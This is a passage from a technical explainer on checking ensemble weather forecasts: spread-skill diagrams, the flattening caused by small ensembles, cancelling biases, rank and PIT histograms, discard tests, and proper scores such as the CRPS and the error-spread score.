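The spread-reliability slope (SRS), fitted through the bins, has approximately the same expected value, because averaging the errors within bins does not undo the sorting. For a reliable ensemble, the formula gives these slopes, where the variation is the standard deviation of $v$ as a percentage of its mean:

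| Variation in true variance | 10 members | 50 members | 100 members |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 percent | 0.04 | 0.20 | 0.33 |
| 30 percent | 0.27 | 0.67 | 0.80 |
| 50 percent | 0.47 | 0.83 | 0.91 |
| 100 percent | 0.69 | 0.92 | 0.96 |

Statisticians call this flattening attenuation, and it affects any regression on a variable measured with error. Kolczynski and colleagues recognized it in their simulations of 20-member ensembles. Their two perfect ensembles had slopes of 0.71 and 0.72, close to the 0.70 the formula gives for their set-up. They needed more than 200 members to get close to the correct slope. In another experiment, they added a constant to the ensemble's variance, and the slope fell to 0.45. The formula gives 0.44, because the constant increases the noise without adding real variation.

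*Investigation of ensemble variance as a measure of true forecast variance*, the later journal version by Kolczynski, Stauffer and colleagues, derives an adjustment factor for ensemble size. The factor allows a fairer comparison between, say, a 10-member and a 50-member ensemble, whose slopes would otherwise differ even if both were perfectly reliable.

If the true uncertainty never changes, $\mathrm{Var}(v)$ is zero and so is the expected slope. For example, suppose a reliable ten-member ensemble forecasts for a place where the true standard deviation is always 2 degrees. The root-mean-square spread is 1.19 degrees in the tenth of cases with the smallest spread and 2.81 degrees in the tenth with the largest. The RMSE is 2.10 degrees in both groups, so the curve is flat. A reader would probably conclude that the ensemble is overconfident when its spread is small and underconfident when it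 is large, although the truth is always drawn from the same distribution as the members.

Having few members also worsens the distance scores. With narrow bins and unlimited data, this ensemble would have an SSREL of about 0.39 degrees, or 0.16 if it had fifty members. An ensemble whose spread reacts too strongly to the weather also produces a curve that is too flat, so the diagram alone can't show whether the cause is that fault or too few members.

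### A simulation with known answers

Rupp and colleagues tested the slope on simulated forecasts, where they could set the true uncertainty themselves. They divided 3,000 cases into five equal groups with true standard deviations of 0.7, 0.85, 1, 1.15 and 1.3. In each case they drew the members and the outcome from normal distributions. They then changed one setting at a time:

| Simulation | Members | Slope found | Slope from the formula |
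|---|---|---|---|
| Reliable, true standard deviation 0.7 to 1.3 | 100 | 0.99 | 0.88 |
| The same with fewer members | 10 | 0.36 | 0.39 |
| Reliable, little real variation (0.925 to 1.075) | 100 | 0.60 | 0.35 |
| Reliable, much real variation (0.475 to 1.525) | 100 | 1.00 | 0.94 |
| Spread varies too little | 100 | 1.78 | 1.42 |
| Spread varies too much | 100 | 0.58 | 0.53 |

For the last two rows, the formula's numerator is the covariance between the variance of the distribution the members are drawn from and the variance of the distribution the outcome is drawn from.

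The slope of 0.99 in the first row is probably high by chance. The average over many such runs should be about 0.88, so 100 members are not enough to remove the flattening. A slope fitted to one set of 3,000 cases is uncertain by roughly 0.06 or 0.07, because single squared errors vary so much. The uncertainty is about 0.15 in the third row, where the spread varies less. All three reliable 100-member runs gave slopes above the formula's values, which is less surprising if they used the same random numbers.

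Rupp and colleagues also reduced the number of cases from 3,000 to 60, keeping 100 members and perfect reliability. One run gave a slope of −0.15 and another gave 1.46. Too few cases can therefore move the slope either way, whereas too few members always pull it towards zero.

Faults can also cancel each other. In the fifth row, the members' variance changes only about a quarter as much as it should, so an ensemble with unlimited members would have a slope of about 4. Sampling noise reduces the slope to 1.42 with 100 members. With about 60 members, the expected slope would be 1 and the ensemble would appear to have no fault.

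### Forecasts two to six weeks ahead

Rupp and colleagues then measured the slope in ECMWF's real forecasts, using days 14 to 46 of forecasts started between December and February, from late 2015 to early 2025. They compared the forecast height of the 1000 hPa pressure surface, which rises and falls with air pressure near the ground, with the ERA5 archive. To study ensemble size, they split the larger ensembles into smaller ones, which gave them 181 forecasts with 100 members, 568 with 50 and 2,840 with 10.

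With 10 members, the slope was close to zero almost everywhere in the northern hemisphere. With 50, it reached 0.62 at a point in central Sweden and was also high in parts of the Pacific and around the Gulf of Mexico. In eastern Canada it stayed near zero even with 100 members.

Rupp and colleagues describe the spread at the Swedish point as fairly reliable. According to the formula, it could be more reliable than that, because even a perfectly reliable 50-member ensemble would have a slope of 0.62 if the true variance typically varied by 27 percent. With the same forecast quality, the slope would rise to about 0.77 with 100 members and fall to 0.23 with ten.

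The result for eastern Canada seems to come from the atmosphere more than from the model. Rupp and colleagues divided the variation in ensemble variance into differences between whole forecasts and day-to-day changes within a forecast. At both places, the day-to-day changes shrank with ensemble size almost exactly as sampling noise should. In Sweden, the differences between forecasts levelled off once the ensemble had about 50 members, so they were real. In Canada, they kept shrinking, as the day-to-day changes did. The uncertainty there hardly changes from one forecast to another, so a larger ensemble would use more computing time without making its spread much more informative.

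Slow changes elsewhere in the atmosphere probably account for the real variation in Sweden. After the polar vortex (the ring of strong winds high above the Arctic) breaks down, the Atlantic storm track tends to move south. Northern Europe then has fewer storms and more predictable weather for several weeks.

Averaging over time helps because the real changes are slow and the noise changes daily. Rupp and colleagues averaged the ensemble variance of each forecast over days 14 to 46, and found that even ten members could then give a higher slope than larger ensembles gave with daily values. Averaging divides the formula's noise term by the number of independent days in the average. In the ten-member simulation, averaging ten independent days with the same true variance would raise the expected slope from 0.39 to 0.87, about the same as for 100 members without averaging.

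The averaged spread can only show which periods are uncertain, not which days. It also differs from the spread of a weekly average, which analysts get by averaging each member over the week before comparing the members. Over the polar Atlantic, averaging the daily spread gave a higher slope than using the spread of the weekly average, which may mean that some of the useful variation there is fairly fast.

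### Good curves from predictable differences

Too few members make a good ensemble look worse, but pooling different kinds of cases can make an uninformative one look better. For example, a large ensemble might always have a spread of 1 degree for forecasts one day ahead, 2 degrees four days ahead and 3 degrees a week ahead, with typical errors of the same size. At any one lead time, the spread does not distinguish one day from another, so it is no more informative than a table with one number for each lead time. But if an analyst puts all the forecasts in the same diagram, the three points lie on the diagonal, and both the slope and the binned correlation are 1.

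Rupp and colleagues left out the first two weeks because spread grows quickly with lead time during that period. They also repeated the analysis for days 28 to 46 and found broadly the same pattern on the map, so any remaining growth in spread does not explain their results.

Pooling places can have the same effect as pooling lead times. Hamill and Juras (2006), in *Measuring forecast skill*, imagined two islands where nobody can forecast the weather, and made each island's forecasts random draws from that island's climate. They then scored forecasts of whether the temperature would be above zero. When they combined the islands, three common scores showed skill because the forecasts reflected which island they were for. This apparent skill increased as they made one island warmer and the other colder.

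Hamill and Juras's example concerns average temperature and scores for yes-or-no events, but the same reasoning applies to spread. If temperatures vary by 1 degree on one of two islands and 3 degrees on the other, large ensembles of random draws from each island's temperatures give two points on the diagonal. Hamill and Juras add that inflated scores make it harder to tell good forecasts from mediocre ones. Spread-skill diagrams have the same problem, because the difference between the islands can hide a failure to identify the more uncertain days on either island.

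Seasonal changes contributed to the slope for Sweden, which fell from 0.63 to 0.41 when Rupp and colleagues removed the usual seasonal changes from both the ensemble variance and the squared error. For temperature near the ground, high slopes in a band across the northern continents came mostly from the change from winter to spring and dropped sharply after the same correction.

Removing the seasons reduces the real variation in spread but leaves the sampling noise, so the formula predicts a lower slope even for a perfect ensemble. A lower slope after this correction therefore does not necessarily mean that the remaining variation in spread is less reliable. The fall from 0.63 to 0.41 is what we would expect if the variation in true variance had dropped from about 27 percent to 17 percent.

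Pooling can also hide a useful relationship. Suppose that in one region, spreads of 1 and 1.5 degrees go with errors of 3 and 4.5 degrees, while in another, spreads of 3 and 4.5 degrees go with errors of 1 and 1.5 degrees. Within each region, the error grows in proportion to the spread. In the combined diagram, the curve generally falls from left to right because the region with the smaller spreads has the larger errors. This reversal is an example of Simpson's paradox.

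The simplest remedy is to draw a separate diagram for each lead time, region and season. If that leaves too few cases, analysts can subtract each group's usual variance and squared error before combining the groups, as Rupp and colleagues did for the seasons. For skill scores, Hamill and Juras suggest calculating the score separately in each climate and then averaging the results, weighted by the number of cases. Analysts could do the same with SSREL or the slope.

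### Many cases but little evidence

A diagram can contain far less evidence than its number of points suggests. The 568 fifty-member forecasts supply almost 19,000 daily pairs of spread and error at each place, but many of these pairs are closely related. If today's forecast is badly wrong about a large area of high pressure, tomorrow's probably will be too. If squared errors on consecutive days have a correlation of 0.8 and that correlation fades steadily over longer gaps, nine days provide about as much information about the average error as one independent day.

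Forecasts started a few days apart also overlap. From June 2023, ECMWF started a new 46-day forecast every day, so dozens of forecasts cover the same date and share the same outcome. Splitting a 100-member ensemble in two adds another estimate of the spread but no new outcome. The 568 forecasts come from only 387 start dates, and all 181 forecasts with 100 members come from two winters.

Slow influences such as El Niño can last a whole winter, so for some purposes the effective sample may be closer to ten winters than to 387 forecasts. With 100 members, some regions had negative slopes or slopes above 1, which Rupp and colleagues attribute to the small number of forecasts. They used the regression through the bin averages to mark places where the slope was not clearly different from zero. That test probably understates the uncertainty because it does not directly account for days or forecasts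 that share the same weather.

A bootstrap gives a more realistic margin of error if it resamples whole blocks of related cases. Each block should contain all closely related cases, such as every day and place in one forecast, both halves of a split ensemble, and any overlapping forecasts. If the weather is related throughout a winter, the block has to cover the whole winter.

Even a sensible bootstrap is unreliable when there are few blocks. Roberts and Vitart (2025), in *Ensemble Reliability and the Signal-to-Noise Paradox in ECMWF Subseasonal Forecasts*, resampled start dates to test a different score, which compares the ensemble mean's correlation with the real outcome to its correlation with a left-out member. The target score is 1. In simulations with a perfectly reliable ensemble, their 95 percent intervals excluded the correct value too often, especially with fewer than 50 start dates.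 Ten winters would give only ten blocks, so the resulting interval would be a rough guide at best.

### Letting one member play the truth

The formula for the slope assumes normally distributed members and requires the true variance, which is unknown for real forecasts. The benchmark described earlier avoids both problems by treating a randomly chosen member of each forecast as the truth. If a forecast covers many days, the same member should be used for every day.

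An ensemble member used as artificial truth is exchangeable with the remaining members by construction, so any departure from the diagonal must come from too few members or cases, or from too little variation in the uncertainty.

Rupp and colleagues found an average slope over the northern hemisphere of 0.395 with an ensemble member as the truth and 0.391 with ERA5 as the truth. The first value is the benchmark for a perfectly reliable 50-member ensemble, so the real forecasts are on average almost exactly as good as such an ensemble would be, although they seem poor against a target slope of 1.

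The benchmark also reproduced most of the regional pattern, although the contrasts between regions were weaker than in the comparison with ERA5. Errors in the model may therefore raise the slope in some places and lower it in others, which a hemispheric average would hide. A comparison with a French forecasting system, CNRM, showed a similar regional pattern, which also suggests that the pattern comes mainly from the atmosphere.

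Dividing the measured slope by the benchmark slope gives an estimate of the slope without sampling noise, because the noise flattens both by nearly the same factor. In the simulation where spread varied too little, the estimate is 1.42 divided by 0.35, or about 4, which is the correct value for an ensemble of unlimited size. The method fails where the benchmark slope is close to zero, as in eastern Canada, because a tiny error in that slope then greatly changes the estimate.

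The benchmark can also prevent false alarms. Roberts and Vitart studied 100-member forecasts from 80 start dates, including forecasts of the North Atlantic Oscillation, a shifting pressure pattern that affects European winter weather. Between days 31 and 37, the bootstrap intervals for their score excluded 1, suggesting that the ensemble was unreliable. But the scores were within the range found by treating members as the truth, so a reliable ensemble could have produced them by chance.

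The range of slopes from repeating the benchmark with other members as the artificial truth leaves out some of the uncertainty. Every repetition uses the same forecasts, so the range reflects which outcome happened to occur, but not which winters were in the sample. Resampling the blocks at the same time accounts for both. When analysts compare the real forecasts with weather station measurements, they should also add random measurement errors of the right size to the artificial truth.

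Another way to remove the flattening is to use different members for sorting and for plotting. The analyst splits each ensemble in half at random, sorts the cases by the spread of one half, and calculates the plotted spread and error from the other half. Sampling error in the first half may still put a case in the wrong bin, but it no longer affects the plotted spread. For a reliable ensemble with independent members, the points should then lie on the diagonal after the correction for the size of the second half. If the true uncertainty never changes, they cluster around a single point instead of forming a flat line. Because only half the members decide the bins, the sorting is noisier, so the points are closer together and a real relationship is harder to see.

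## Can an ensemble pass the test and still be wrong?

An ensemble's spread can match its error even when its forecasts have serious faults. The spread-skill diagram misses some faults because it uses only the mean and standard deviation of the members, and others because they cancel when it averages the errors within each bin. *Ensemble Verification I* (Leutbecher, 2024), from ECMWF's training course, lists the comparison of spread and error as one of four checks on reliability, along with bias, the rank histogram and the reliability diagram.

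### Faults that cancel

Dirkson and Buehner worked out what we test when we compare an ensemble's overall spread with its error. Over many cases, a single member's forecasts have mean $\mu_x$ and variance $\sigma_x^2$, and the truth has mean $\mu_y$ and variance $\sigma_y^2$. These variances measure how much the weather changes from day to day, not how much the members disagree on one day. Two members have covariance $C_{xx}$, which is large if they rise and fall together, and each member has covariance $C_{xy}$ with the truth.

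If the members are exchangeable with one another, but not necessarily with the truth, a large ensemble has

$$\mathbb{E}[s^2]=\sigma_x^2-C_{xx},\qquad \mathbb{E}\left[(y-\bar{x})^2\right]=\sigma_y^2+C_{xx}-2C_{xy}+(\mu_x-\mu_y)^2$$

Subtracting the second from the first gives the expected value of the spread-error difference $\delta$, which holds for any number of members because $\delta$ already includes the correction for ensemble size:

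$$\mathbb{E}[\delta]=-(\mu_x-\mu_y)^2+(\sigma_x^2-\sigma_y^2)-2\,(C_{xx}-C_{xy})$$

In a reliable ensemble, all three brackets are zero. But the sum can also be zero when none of them is, because a positive term can offset the negative ones.

Dirkson and Buehner simulated three such ensembles, each with 50 members and 100,000 cases. In all three, the truth had a mean of 0, a variance of 1, and a correlation of 0.9 with each member. The last two columns give the values for a large ensemble.

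| Experiment | Mean bias | Variance of a member | Covariance between members | Covariance with the truth | Ensemble variance | Squared error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −0.3 | 1.09 | 0.94 | 0.94 | 0.15 | 0.15 |
| 2 | 0 | 4.00 | 3.30 | 1.80 | 0.70 | 0.70 |
| 3 | 0 | 0.60 | 0.50 | 0.70 | 0.10 | 0.10 |

The first ensemble has too much spread, but its bias makes the error equally large. Removing the bias cuts the squared error to 0.06, and the spread is then 1.6 times the error. Dirkson and Buehner note that this could happen if developers widened an ensemble to make up for a bias.

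The second experiment has no bias to remove. The ensemble variance is 4 − 3.3 = 0.7, and the squared error is 1 + 3.3 − 2 × 1.8 = 0.7. The members typically depart from normal by twice as much as the truth does. On average, the truth is 0.54 times as far from normal as the ensemble mean. Multiplying the ensemble mean by 0.54 would cut its RMSE from 0.84 to 0.15, so the spread of 0.84 that passed the test is more than five times as large as it needs to be.

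The rank histogram doesn't reveal this either. To draw one, the analyst sorts the members of each forecast from lowest to highest and counts how often the truth falls in each of the $M+1$ possible places. A reliable ensemble gives a flat histogram. Usually, a U shape indicates underdispersion, a dome indicates overdispersion, and a slope indicates bias. The histogram is also flat in the second experiment, because two patterns balance exactly over all cases. When the ensemble mean is far from normal, the truth falls among the least extreme members, and when it is near normal, the truth falls too close to the middle.

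The third ensemble has the opposite fault. Its members vary too little, so in unusual weather the truth falls among the most extreme members. Spread still equals error, and the rank histogram is again flat.

A reliability diagram, which plots event frequency against predicted probability, shows both faults. For example, the true value exceeds its 95th percentile 5 percent of the time, but the second ensemble gives this event an average probability of 21 percent, and the third gives it less than 2 percent.

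Dirkson and Buehner found the same pattern in Canada's operational 20-member ensemble. They examined five-day temperature forecasts over North America from two summer months, at a level less than a kilometre above sea level. In a large region of the southeastern United States, the forecasts varied too much from day to day, but the excess in variance was about twice the excess in covariance, so the two cancelled. After removing the mean bias, they found no significant difference between spread and error, and the rank histogram was roughly flat. The ensemble still predicted very high temperatures too often.

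This example covers one season and one variable, so it shows that the problem can occur in practice but not how common it is. However, the variance and covariance biases generally had the same sign in other regions, at other levels and for other variables, so they often offset each other at least partly.

The remedy that Dirkson and Buehner propose is to report three statistics separately, for each place and lead time:

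- the mean bias, $\mu_x-\mu_y$;
- the variance bias, $\sigma_x^2-\sigma_y^2$;
- the predictability bias, which is the correlation between members minus the correlation between a member and the truth.

For the second experiment, these values are 0, 3 and −0.075, so the fault is obvious. With real observations, the analyst also has to subtract the variance of the measurement errors from the observed variance.

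Analysts who prefer to keep the usual comparison can add a check on day-to-day variation. Marzban, Wang and colleagues recommend a quantile-quantile plot for this in *On the Effect of Correlations on Rank Histograms*. The analyst sorts all of a member's forecasts and all the observations, then plots one sorted list against the other. In the second experiment, the points would form a line with a slope of 2 instead of 1. If the mean and variance are both right and spread equals error, the equation for $\delta$ implies that the covariance bias must be zero.

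### Would binning by spread help?

Dirkson and Buehner's proof concerns averages over all cases, but binning by spread would not solve the problem in their experiments. They used a multivariate normal distribution, in which the spread varies between cases only because of sampling noise, and that noise is unrelated to the error. Every bin in the second experiment would therefore have an RMSE of about 0.84, giving the same flat curve that a reliable ensemble produces when the true uncertainty never changes.

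In real forecasts, binning may reveal these faults. If the spread is larger in unusual weather, the faults may cancel in some bins but not in others, and some points would then lie off the diagonal. But the faults could also cancel within every bin, so points on the diagonal do not rule them out.

Sorting by the ensemble mean is a better way to find this fault, and is fair because the ensemble mean is known before the outcome. In the second experiment, the RMSE is 0.15 when the ensemble mean is exactly normal and 1.67 when it is two standard deviations from normal, while the typical spread is 0.84 in both cases. Dirkson and Buehner credit Bishop and Shanley (2008) with using this kind of sorting to reveal the fault that a flat rank histogram does not show.

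The three statistics are averages over all cases, so an ensemble with the same spread every day can pass all of them even if some days are much harder to forecast than others. A spread-skill diagram would at least show the points clustered at one spread.

### Bias that looks like underdispersion

As noted earlier, a constant bias can make an ensemble look underdispersed. The analyst can remove such a bias before comparing spread with error. Dirkson and Buehner describe the "reliability budget" of Rodwell and colleagues (2016), which does this. With $b$ for the average error at one place over $N$ cases, and the other symbols as before, it is

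$$\delta_{\text{budget}}=\frac{M+1}{M}S^2-\frac{N}{N-1}\left(\epsilon^2_{\text{measured}}-b^2\right)+\sigma_o^2$$

The factor $N/(N-1)$ is needed because the bias is estimated from the same cases. With many cases and perfect observations, the five-member ensemble with a variance of 5 that always runs 2 degrees too cold has a squared error of 6 + 4 = 10. Subtracting the squared bias leaves 6, the value a reliable five-member ensemble with that variance should have.

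The analyst has to remove the bias separately at each place. If forecasts are 2 degrees too warm in one city and 2 degrees too cold in another, their average error is zero, but each bias still adds 4 to the squared error.

A bias that changes with the weather is harder to find. *Interpretation of rank histograms for verifying ensemble forecasts* (2001) warns that such a conditional bias can produce the U shape that analysts usually take for a lack of spread. Dirkson and Buehner analyse an example from Marzban and colleagues in which the members vary twice as much as the truth from day to day. The correlation is 0.9 between any two members and between each member and the truth. This ensemble has twice the spread it needs, even though its variance is 0.4 and its squared error is 1.0, which would usually suggest too little spread. Halving every member's departure from normal reduces both to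 0.1 and makes the ensemble perfectly reliable. Widening the ensemble to match the original error would therefore have been a mistake.

The attributes diagram exposes this kind of bias. In the version that Haynes and colleagues use for continuous quantities, the analyst groups cases by the ensemble mean and plots the average observation in each group against the ensemble mean. For a large, reliable ensemble, the points should lie on the diagonal. In the example just described, they would form a line with a slope of 0.5, and in Dirkson and Buehner's second and third experiments the slopes would be about 0.54 and 1.4. For the dewpoint networks that Haynes and colleagues tested, the points lay close to the diagonal. The largest departure was about −2°C, at the lowest dewpoints that one network predicted.

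### Spread that never changes

An ensemble with the same spread every day can have a perfect SSREL, but the discard test, which removes the cases with the highest spread, shows that its spread doesn't track its error. In the earlier example of calm and stormy days, the RMSE over all days is 2.24 degrees. If the spread is larger on stormy days, discarding the half of the days with the highest spread lowers the RMSE to 1 degree, even if every spread is half as large as it should be. If the spread is larger on calm days, the RMSE rises to 3 degrees. If the spread is constant, the choice of days to discard is arbitrary, and the RMSE stays at 2.24 degrees on average.

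Haynes and colleagues reduce the test to two numbers. With $\epsilon_1,\dots,\epsilon_F$ for the errors at $F$ increasing discard fractions, the monotonicity fraction (MF) is the share of steps at which the error does not rise, and the discard improvement (DI) is the average fall per step:

$$\mathrm{MF}=\frac{1}{F-1}\sum_{i=1}^{F-1}\mathbb{1}(\epsilon_i\ge\epsilon_{i+1}),\qquad \mathrm{DI}=\frac{1}{F-1}\sum_{i=1}^{F-1}(\epsilon_i-\epsilon_{i+1})=\frac{\epsilon_1-\epsilon_F}{F-1}$$

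Haynes and colleagues recommend using both MF and DI. MF doesn't measure how much the error falls, so tiny improvements can give a perfect score. DI depends only on the first and last errors, because the errors between them cancel. In their synthetic example, the network with Monte Carlo dropout had an MF of only 0.30, so the error usually rose as they discarded more cases. Its DI was still slightly positive, at 0.019, because the error fell sharply at the last step.

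The same method did better at ranking the dewpoint cases. The dropout network's spread was far too small, with a spread-skill ratio of 0.17, but it still contained some information about which cases were uncertain. Its MF was 1.00, the same as for the other three networks, but its DI was 0.09, compared with at least 0.33 for the others.

Haynes and colleagues also claim the reverse, that a spread-skill plot can follow the diagonal even if the model cannot rank its predictions by uncertainty. Taken literally, this is impossible if the spread varies and the bins are narrow. When spread equals error in every bin, the bins with larger spread also have larger errors, so discarding their cases must lower the RMSE of the rest, apart from sampling noise.

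An ensemble can pass the test and still be wrong in a weaker sense. If its spread never changes, the diagram has a single point on the diagonal, but the spread can't rank cases by their expected error. If the bins are wide, the spread may rank the cases within each bin incorrectly. An ensemble may also rank cases correctly on average while missing much of what makes their errors differ.

Suppose an ensemble correctly classifies days as calm or stormy only 80 percent of the time. Of the days it classifies as calm, 20 percent are stormy, and the whole group's RMSE is 1.61 degrees. Of the days it classifies as stormy, 20 percent are calm, and the group's RMSE is 2.72 degrees. If the ensemble's spread is 1.61 for the first group and 2.72 for the second, both points lie exactly on the diagonal.

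MF doesn't reveal the confusion either, because the error falls when the high-spread days are discarded. But it falls only to 1.61 degrees, whereas an ensemble that identified every stormy day would reduce it to 1 degree. Without a better ensemble for comparison, neither the diagram nor the discard test would show that an improvement was possible.

### The wrong shape

Two distributions can have the same mean and standard deviation but different shapes. Suppose a cold front is equally likely to arrive before noon, making the temperature 10 degrees, or later, leaving it at 20. An ensemble with half its members at each temperature has a mean of 15 and a spread of about 5. An ensemble whose members follow a normal distribution can have the same mean and spread. The RMSE of the ensemble mean is 5 degrees for both, so their points on the spread-skill diagram coincide. But the second ensemble gives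 a 38 percent probability to temperatures between 12.5 and 17.5 degrees, which never occur.

The probability integral transform (PIT), the share of the predicted distribution that lies below the observed value, shows the difference. Its histogram over many cases should be flat. In the normal ensemble, an observation of 10 degrees has a PIT of 0.16 and one of 20 degrees has a PIT of 0.84, so the histogram consists of two spikes. Haynes and colleagues describe the PIT histogram as a generalization of the rank histogram. It also works for models that predict a distribution directly, but not for yes-or-no outcomes.

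Skewed quantities such as rainfall cause similar trouble. If rainfall follows an exponential distribution with a mean of 5 mm, its standard deviation is also 5 mm. A normal distribution with the same mean and standard deviation would have the right spread, but it would give a 16 percent chance of negative rainfall. It would put the chance of more than 20 mm at 0.1 percent, when the correct figure is 1.8 percent.

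In the synthetic test by Haynes and colleagues, the network that predicted a normal distribution had the best SSREL, but one that predicted a more flexible distribution had a flatter PIT histogram, with a root-mean-square departure from flat of 0.006 compared with 0.013. For dewpoint, the PIT histogram of the network with several outputs had a small hump at the left edge. Haynes and colleagues interpret the hump as a slight tendency to predict values that are too high, which was not visible in any of their other plots.

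A flat histogram doesn't prove reliability either. Haynes and colleagues recall an example from *Interpretation of rank histograms for verifying ensemble forecasts* that mixes three kinds of faulty forecast. Suppose the truth has a standard deviation of 1. A third of the forecasts are 0.5 too high, a third are 0.5 too low, and both groups have a spread of 1. The remaining third are unbiased but have too much spread, at 1.3. The histogram is almost flat, and the overall spread-skill ratio is 1.03.

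Binning by spread does help here. The RMSE is 1.12 where the spread is 1 and 1.00 where the spread is 1.3, so the first point is above the diagonal and the second is below. In this version, the two biased groups have too little spread for their errors, whereas Haynes and colleagues say that the plot would catch the example because all three groups have excessive spread.

An uneven histogram can also arise by chance, especially if forecasts on neighbouring days have similar errors. Marzban and colleagues simulated a reliable ensemble with a correlation of 0.7 between consecutive days, and one run produced a clear slope that looked like bias. Repeating the simulation showed that the slope was due to chance. For real forecasts, they estimated this chance variation by resampling blocks of about three months. Bröcker (2018) notes in *Assessing the reliability of ensemble forecasting systems under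 serial dependence* that earlier tests for flatness all assumed independent ranks, and develops tests that allow for the correlation.

### The wrong relationship between places

All the checks so far test one quantity at a time. Suppose a reliable ensemble predicts rainfall in ten valleys that drain into the same river. If we shuffle the members separately in each valley, every valley keeps the same set of forecasts, so its mean, spread, spread-skill diagram and PIT histogram don't change. But a member with heavy rain in one valley no longer tends to have heavy rain in the next.

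If the standard deviation of rainfall is 1 mm in each of the ten valleys and the valleys always get wetter or drier together, the standard deviation of the total rainfall is 10 mm. Shuffling reduces it to 3.2 mm, so the ensemble would seriously underestimate the risk of a flood. It would also overestimate the differences between valleys.

The simplest check is to draw the diagram for the quantity that matters, here total rainfall. *Interpretation of rank histograms for verifying ensemble forecasts* makes the same point about rank histograms, which can be flat for single variables but uneven for combinations of them. The problem also arises with different variables at one place, such as temperature and humidity, and with consecutive days.

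Rank histograms can also cover several quantities at once. *Enhancing multivariate post-processed visibility predictions utilizing CAMS forecasts* (2024) uses several kinds. One averages the observation's ranks over all the quantities, and analysts read its shape in the usual way. Another uses band depth, which measures how central the whole set of observed values is among the members. In that histogram, a U shape means the ensemble's correlations are too weak, and a dome means they are too strong.

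### Why a diagram score is not a proper score

A scoring rule assigns a number to each forecast once the outcome is known. Gneiting and Raftery (2005), in *Strictly Proper Scoring Rules, Prediction, and Estimation*, call a rule proper if forecasters get the best expected score by reporting the distribution they believe. It is strictly proper if every other distribution gets a worse expected score.

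SSREL is not a scoring rule. Ferro points out in *Fair scores for ensemble forecasts* that checks on spread and skill describe a set of forecasts and do not score individual forecasts. With unlimited data, an honest forecaster would get a perfect SSREL, but so would one who gave the same spread every day and withheld everything they knew about which days are uncertain.

With limited data, a forecaster can improve the expected SSREL by withholding information. In the earlier comparison of four ensembles, ensemble A had spreads from 0.5 to 2.5 degrees, all exactly right. With 1,000 cases and five bins, noise alone gives it an expected SSREL of 0.06. If the forecaster instead gave a spread of 1.66 degrees every day, all the cases would fall in one bin and the expected SSREL would be about 0.04.

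Scoring each case separately doesn't automatically solve the problem. Brehmer and Gneiting (2018), in *Properization*, discuss several rules that combine spread and error but are not proper. Adding the variance to the squared error encourages forecasters to claim zero spread. Dividing the squared error by the variance encourages them to claim as much spread as possible. A more natural choice is to square the gap between them, writing $\mu$ and $\sigma^2$ for the mean and variance of the forecast:

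$$\left(\sigma^2-(y-\mu)^2\right)^2$$

This rule also fails if the distribution is skewed. Suppose a forecaster knows that rainfall follows the exponential distribution described above, with a mean of 5 mm and a variance of 25 mm². The forecaster would get the best expected score by reporting a mean of 10 mm and a variance of 50 mm².

### What the CRPS adds

The continuous ranked probability score (CRPS) avoids these problems by using the whole distribution. If $X$ and $X'$ are independent draws from the forecast distribution, it is

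$$\mathrm{CRPS}=\mathbb{E}|X-y|-\tfrac{1}{2}\,\mathbb{E}|X-X'|$$

The first term is the average distance from the forecast to the outcome. The second rewards spread by just enough that overstating or understating uncertainty doesn't improve the score on average. Lower scores are better. The CRPS is strictly proper for distributions with a finite mean, so in the cold front example, the two-peaked ensemble would have a better expected score than the normal one.

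The five forecasts of 18, 20, 21, 22 and 24 degrees are on average 4 degrees from the reading of 25. The average distance between members, counting each member's zero distance from itself, is 2.24 degrees. The CRPS is the first average minus half the second, or 4 − 1.12 = 2.88 degrees.

Ferro shows that this usual calculation is unfair because it tends to favour members drawn from an overconfident distribution. Leaving out the zero distances removes the problem. The average distance between different members is then 2.8 degrees, and the fair CRPS is 2.60. If the observations are noisy, Brehmer and Gneiting suggest adding the same kind of noise to the forecast before scoring it.

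The CRPS and SSREL can rank models in opposite orders, as the dewpoint results of Haynes and colleagues show:

| Output of the network | RMSE (°C) | SSREL (°C) | CRPS (°C) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flexible distribution | 5.16 | 0.22 | 2.62 |
| Normal distribution | 4.97 | 0.31 | 2.52 |
| Several outputs | 4.89 | 0.33 | 2.38 |

The network with the best SSREL has the worst CRPS, probably in part because its mean prediction is the least accurate. The CRPS depends on both accuracy and how well calibrated the uncertainty is, so a poor value could come from either.

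A single CRPS value also doesn't show whether a better forecast was possible. In Dirkson and Buehner's second experiment, the CRPS would be about 0.47. Multiplying the mean by 0.54 and reducing the spread to 0.15 would lower it to about 0.08, but an analyst who hadn't tried this would have no reason to think 0.47 was poor. Analysts sometimes split the CRPS into parts and report the reliability part separately. Dirkson and Buehner found that this part was close to zero for ensembles with the same kind of cancelling faults, so it failed to detect them, just as the rank histogram did.

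The average CRPS over many places also ignores how the places are related. The energy score, which extends the CRPS to several quantities at once, takes this into account. In one comparison in *A dataset of one-dimensional idealized probabilistic fields* (2026), the two scores ranked the competing forecasts identically. But those forecasts used the same covariance between places, so the comparison could not show how well the energy score detects a wrong covariance.

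### What the error-spread score adds

The error-spread score repairs the squared gap between variance and squared error by adding a term for skewness. With $e=y-\mu$, and $\gamma$ for the average cubed departure of the forecast distribution from its mean, it is

$$\mathrm{ES}=\left(\sigma^2-e^2+\frac{e\,\gamma}{\sigma^2}\right)^2$$

Brehmer and Gneiting confirm that this version is proper if the fourth powers of the forecast values have a finite average. Lower scores are again better.

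Christensen, Moroz and Palmer (2015), in *Evaluation of ensemble forecast uncertainty using a new proper score*, used the error-spread score to compare ECMWF's ensemble with a system whose spread never changed. They built the second system by surrounding ECMWF's single high-resolution forecast with the distribution of its past errors. This system was perfectly reliable over the whole period, but it could not distinguish predictable days from unpredictable ones. The error-spread score separated the two systems, while the other scores they tried were comparatively insensitive to the difference.

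If the errors are normally distributed, a large ensemble with a spread of 1 degree on calm days and 3 degrees on stormy days has an expected error-spread score of 82, compared with 98 for one whose spread is always 2.24. The expected CRPS is 1.13 for the first and 1.21 for the second. Getting the spread right each day improves the error-spread score by 16 percent but the CRPS by only 7 percent. The disadvantage of the error-spread score is that it depends on the fourth power of the error, so stormy days dominate it. The first ensemble's score averages 162 on stormy days and only 2 on calm days.

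*Decomposition of a New Proper Score for Verification of Ensemble Forecasts* (Christensen, 2015) divides the score into three parts. The reliability part measures whether the forecast standard deviation and skewness match the observed errors. The resolution part rewards forecasts whose standard deviation and skewness change with the predictability of the weather, so an ensemble with constant spread lacks resolution. The third part depends only on the observed errors.

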